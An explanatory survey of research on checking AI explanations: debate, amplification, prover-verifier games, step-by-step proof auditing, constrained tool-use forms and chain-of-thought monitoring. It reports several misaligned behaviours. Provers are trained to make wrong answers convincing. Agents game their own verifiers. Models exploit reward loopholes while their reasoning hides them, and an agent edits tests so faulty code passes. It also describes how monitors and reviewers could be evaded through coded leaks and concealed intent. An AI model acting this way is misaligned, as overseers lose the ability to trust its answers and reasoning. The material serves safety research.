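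An honest claimant in the prime-counting debate has no such freedom, because each count has only one true value. The leak comes from the tolerance needed to allow for uncertainty in human judgements.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting the rival also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, since averaging mostly cancels random errors but not a steady shift. With a window of 10,000 steps, a claimant that shifts its figures by 1/15,000 or more wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased claimant with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The check gives the judge more work and catches only this kind of leak. It would not detect a debater choosing which true facts about the bridge to mention.

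### Cutting the explanation into pieces

In a debate, one person must still read the whole exchange, and Carro's 600-word debates had room for up to about 17,000 bits. Christiano has explored a way to show each person far less, based on a thought experiment called HCH, which stands recursively for "humans consulting HCH". A person has, say, 15 minutes to answer a question, but may pass smaller questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. If each person asks ten others and the tree has four levels, 1,111 people work on the question. Nobody can copy a person, so in practice an AI system would learn to imitate the answers a person gives with the system's help, and the improved system would then help with the next round. Christiano calls this process amplification. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as closely related to debate, since both reduce a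 hard question to pieces that a person can judge.

One person in the tree might read something that corrupts them and pass it on. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly with whoever is asking. He hopes that a large group could break any question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, so that no reader ever receives one. Nobody knows how to measure the complexity of the simplest attack, or the length of Armstrong and O'Rourke's shortest harmful message.

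Christiano guessed that readers would probably be safe if they could receive only 10⁸ different messages (about 27 bits) and probably unsafe with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ messages is every possible two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ is roughly every seven-word phrase. A thousand people working full time could examine all 10⁸ messages in about ten months, at a minute each. They could therefore check beforehand how a reader reacts to every possible message, just as people can plan for both answers on a one-bit channel. William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that if people know how the reader responds to every possible message, they can replace the reader with a table of those responses.

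The readers handle longer texts by passing references to them. One reader might receive the message "a sentence made of the words in this list", without seeing the words, and decide which other readers should look at them. In one of Christiano's examples, a reader fails badly on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different reader sees each word and reports only what it contributes to the meaning, the group could understand the sentence without anyone reading the phrase.

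### What gets lost in the pieces

Many judgements depend on how the parts fit together. Suppose a patient takes 20 medicines from a list of 10,000, and each reader may see the names of two. Each reader could receive any of 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ ordered pairs, which is just within Christiano's guess about what is safe. It takes 190 readers to check every pair of the patient's medicines. But if the danger arises only when three particular medicines combine, all 190 will report no problem. Checking every group of three takes 1,140 readers, and each must be able to receive any of 10¹² messages.

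This loss is manageable if someone knows which combinations matter, but it is worse when people can't say what they are looking for. A translator who reads a whole sentence uses knowledge they could not write down as rules, and Christiano accepts that readers who see only fragments would translate less well. Wei Dai argued that they would also understand requests less well, because they would take ambiguous language too literally and might not notice the ambiguity. If someone asked for help making money, the system might hack into a bank without knowing the person would object.

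Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence rather than of cooperation, and that a competent system should usually avoid it. The system could also make up for what its readers cannot see by consulting outside sources, including human experts. Wei Dai answered that consulting an expert raises the same problem. Showing the expert long passages risks corrupting them, and showing only short ones loses their knowledge in the same way.

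Debate has an advantage over simply splitting the reading among people, because a rival system can search for the combination that matters. In the medicines example, it could name the three that are dangerous together, and the judge would have to consider only those. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about choosing a holiday destination. If people can compare two destinations at a time, a system in a debate has to name the best one or lose to a rival that does. Without a rival, finding the best of 1,024 destinations takes 1,023 comparisons over ten rounds.

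Christiano tried combining the two ideas in a game about the contents of an image. A debater says the image shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about one ear by saying that two lines meet there at an angle of 60 degrees, and so on until the argument is about a single pixel. After three rounds, he thought the honest player could win quite easily. He concluded that people who see only tiny pieces could probably classify images by following such arguments in reverse, though the process would be nothing like how a person recognizes a cat at a glance.

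The system can also be unsafe even if each reader is safe. A commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that readers who pass references to each other can together carry out any computation. An adversary could therefore get them to run a harmful program one harmless step at a time.

There is little evidence on whether people can work like this. Christiano experimented with splitting up programming tasks and became more optimistic, but remained unsure whether the approach was practical. Ought, a research organization, planned experiments on whether people who don't know a subject could solve a textbook problem by dividing it up and working for only 15 minutes each. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that the scalability of both amplification and debate seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some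 reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. He still considered splitting up the work a plausible way to protect readers, but added a note to his original proposal that the particular method he had described could not work on its own.

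## Can a system be trained to give explanations that are easy to check, and at what cost?

Debate and split-up reading try to protect people by controlling what they read. Researchers can also change how the system writes by rewarding it for legible explanations, which let a person or a weaker system easily follow and check an answer. Because wrong answers can also win a reader's approval, the training has to punish explanations that make wrong answers look right, as well as reward approval.

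### A game between two networks

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks in a game based on the prover and verifier of complexity theory. The verifier gets a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover gets a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

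One task was to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover network learned to send the plus sign's coordinates as a certificate, and the verifier network learned to check that spot. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejects it. In an image with 1,024 possible positions, the coordinates take only 10 bits.

Training finds such a protocol only if the networks adapt to each other in the right order. Suppose the prover commits to a way of writing first, and the verifier then adapts to it. The prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If half the true answers are "yes" and the messages carry no information, the verifier's best estimate is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90% when the answer is "yes" and 10% when it is "no", the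 average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, so the prover does best by sending uninformative messages.

If the verifier commits to a rule first, the prover has to work with that rule. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits before it sees the question, every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol. If both networks choose at once, there can also be a bad equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover and neither can do better by changing alone.

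In simulations on two algorithmic tasks, the verifiers stayed reliable even when the researchers froze them and optimized the prover's messages to fool them. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, extended the game to school mathematics, where the prover has to find an answer and write out a solution. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it. Training went in rounds:

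1. The researchers split a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for each model, so that the models never trained on the same problem.
2. A fresh verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
3. A fresh prover received one of two roles at random for each problem. The helpful prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. The sneaky prover had to write incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
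4. The round ended when the sneaky solutions scored as well as the helpful ones. The new solutions then joined the next verifier's training examples.

The reward compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts score 3, 1, −1 and −3, which average zero. In the helpful role, the top attempt earns 3 if it is correct and loses 3 if it is wrong. The two below-average attempts each lose 1, correct or not. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but it worked less well. They suspect this was because the two provers quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

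### The accuracy lost

For comparison, the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. In the main test of legibility, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without scratch paper or a calculator. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the prover's training continued.

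Over the rounds of the game, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. These figures are for 2024 models on school mathematics, so they are weak evidence about the size of the loss today.

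The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculates that they need four gallons instead of three and that each owes $100 instead of $75. In a pilot study, ten contractors caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

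The method worked only for some gaps in size between the models. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote poorly legible solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not get harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all. That would be a serious limit for people who want explanations from a system far more capable than they are.

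The method also needs known answers during training, because otherwise nobody can tell which convincing solutions are wrong. When the researchers rewarded a prover for the verifier's score alone, the verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but they found no significant improvement in human judgement in the same flawed pilot. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

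### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overstated the loss, because one text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn its working into a legible proof. Kim and Lee built such a pair in 2026, with a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that had to keep the solver's answer. They gave a sneaky version of the translator the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it, and this version wrote convincing solutions for wrong answers.

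| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

Using the translator lost one right answer in 1,024. The comparison with the older method may make the new one look better than it is, because Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI and their version of the older method lost far more accuracy than the original did. They suggest that the older method may do badly partly because its prover cannot reason before it writes the proof.

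Kim and Lee ran no human trials, so it is still unknown whether the translations help people. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. They call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if its explanation does not describe how the solver found that answer. A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total, and a good explanation of a wrong answer has to reveal the mistake.

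### A checker that people write themselves

Kirchner's verifier is a neural network, and testing it against several attacks cannot rule out others that would work. The self-proving models in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit and co-authors, avoid this problem by using a verifier with fixed rules. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that this verifier still checks every answer after training, while Kirchner's is used to train the prover.

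Amit and co-authors trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove the result. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and give 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The equation means that any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor can be larger. The model may fail to produce a proof, but when the verifier accepts one, the answer is correct, regardless of how the model behaves on other questions.

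The proof still leaves the model some choice. The numbers −2 and 3 work as well as 1 and −1, and 500 pairs of numbers between −999 and 999 pass the check, so the choice of pair can carry almost 9 bits. A rule that accepts only the smallest pair would remove this choice. The main limitation is that someone has to know how to check the answer. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this work and several similar projects rely on verifiers that people wrote by hand, and nobody has written one for most questions in ordinary language.

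### Auditing an explanation step by step

A system can write its reasons in a form that is stricter than free prose but looser than formal proof, and that exposes gaps. In Saldivar and Slivinski's *Theoria* (2026), one AI model solves a problem and another rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the solution has established so far. Every step to a new state must be justified by a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem.

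AI judges then check each step separately. They ask whether the justification accounts for every change between the two states, or in symbols

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ)

where Δ is the set of changes between the states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the stated evidence allows. For example, suppose a solution moves from "x² = 5x" to "x = 5" by dividing both sides by x. In prose this looks harmless. But the division requires x not to be zero, and if neither the problem nor an earlier step has established that, the judge should reject the step. The solution has missed x = 0.

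Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on 185 difficult questions. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all 185. But the system also declined 58 correct answers. A much simpler method did about as well. When the researchers asked an AI judge to rate its confidence in each whole solution and kept the 105 with the highest scores, 97 were right with one judge and 98 with another.

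The typed steps helped more when the researchers planted errors in 95 proofs:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by judges checking typed steps | Caught by a judge reading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden assumption | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all the gain came from catching hidden assumptions. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this, since a wrong number is visible in either format but a missing assumption is easy to overlook in prose. The model that generated the planted errors wasn't trained to fool these particular judges, and one that was might fool them more often. The judges were also all AI models, so it is unclear whether people would find the steps easier to check.

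The states are still free text, written as sentences in ordinary language. If the first state has "at least" where the problem has "at most", the answer can be wrong even if every later step is valid, which is another instance of the specification gap. A separate judge compares the first state with the problem to catch such mistakes, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle ones can get through.

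### Fixed fields in place of reasons

An AI agent that uses tools, for example to export customer records, often attaches a sentence saying why. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, replace most of that sentence with a form. The agent fills in fields such as the tool, the purpose, the expected effect, the risk level and any untrusted documents it relied on. A server checks the entries against facts it holds independently, then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. The form cannot give the agent new permissions.

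For a quantity such as the number of records to export, the server requires

actual request ≤ claimed limit ≤ limit the user authorized

If the user authorized exporting up to 100 records and the agent claims it will export at most 50 but requests 500, the server rejects the request. If the agent requests 50, it can claim any limit from 50 to 100 and still pass. That leaves it 51 choices, or about 5.7 bits, compared with perhaps hundreds of bits in a free-form sentence.

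Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, including 96 with serious contradictions, and the server gave the specified result in all of them. This shows that the program follows its own rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would stop a real attacker. When language models filled in the forms, the results agreed in only 156 of 224 attempts. In 12 attacks adapted from another benchmark, existing controls already kept every action from going ahead automatically, and the new check changed those results to refusals.

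The form still includes short free-text summaries for the people who run the system. The server ignores them when it decides, but Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they could leak information in coded form. The summaries may also sway the people who review doubtful actions. A system that must not influence its reviewers would have to omit the summaries, leaving the reviewers with only the fields.

### Practising against the check

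A check can become less reliable once a system optimizes against it. Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested this in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* with an AI agent that designs prediction programs and explains its choices. If the agent writes that a customer's age matters for predicting credit risk, the checker removes age from the data, retrains the program and measures how much its accuracy falls. The explanation's basic score is the average fall in accuracy over all the agent's claims, with any gain counted as zero.

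An average like this rewards an agent for making fewer claims. Suppose an agent makes eight claims, and testing two of them lowers accuracy by 0.04 and 0.02, while testing the other six makes no difference. The score is 0.06 ÷ 8 = 0.0075. If the agent drops the six claims that made no difference, the score rises to 0.03, although the program is the same. If it then drops the weaker of the remaining two, the score rises to 0.04, but readers lose a true and useful reason.

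In the agent's original configuration, the explanation score hardly affected the search for better programs, so the lack of gaming there was not evidence that the score resists gaming. Lee and colleagues then increased the score's influence more than a hundredfold. The agent still did not shorten its lists of claims, though it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of six tasks when told to. They do not consider this good evidence that the check is robust, because the runs were short and the agent's feedback never mentioned the number of claims.

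The clearest warning came when the agent could test claims before committing to them. On a credit-scoring task, the share of its claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanation's score on fresh data fell from 0.034 to 0.016, so the pass rate alone was misleading. Special scoring rules for small programs may explain some of the fall, and the study used only one model and one checker, so the result is preliminary. But it fits the rule for spot-checked proofs, where the prover must commit before learning what the verifier will read.

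### Does the explanation have to show how the system reached its answer?

An explanation can help a person check a single answer even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer, as Fok and Weld argued with their mazes. The numbers that prove 53 is the greatest common divisor are valid whatever method produced them. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns the model's own reasoning. A solution can have either quality without the other. Kim and Lee's translator relies on this, since it writes its proof after another model has found the answer.

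People or monitoring programs can also look for signs of bad intent in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For example, the reasoning might include an agent's plan to edit a test so that faulty code passes. A tidy justification written afterwards is worthless for this purpose, because the reader wants to know what the agent was trying to do. The checks above do not show this. Lee's method can show that a stated reason matters to the finished program, but it cannot rule out other reasons for the choice.

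Such reasoning often leaves out what influenced a model, as the tests with hints showed. In similar tests in 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39%. They also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned the reward without the work. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of these tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

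Korbak and many co-authors still argued in 2025 that reading this reasoning is worthwhile. On a hard enough task, a model may be unable to succeed without writing out some intermediate steps. Using an easy hint or loophole requires no such steps, which may be why Chen's models could do so without mentioning it. Korbak and co-authors warned that developers could lose this opportunity by training models to make their reasoning look good, or by adopting designs that reason without words.

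That warning applies to training for legibility. Kirchner's game rewarded the text in which the prover did its reasoning, and the researchers cautioned that such pressure might encourage a model to hide its intent. A separate translator avoids this if developers apply the legibility reward only to the translator. People would then get a polished proof for checking the answer, and a monitoring program could read the solver's rough working for signs of bad intent.

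People don't need to see the working, since the monitor could send them a one-bit alarm. But the absence of an alarm guarantees nothing, unlike a proof checker's verdict, because the solver may have left the incriminating step out of its working.
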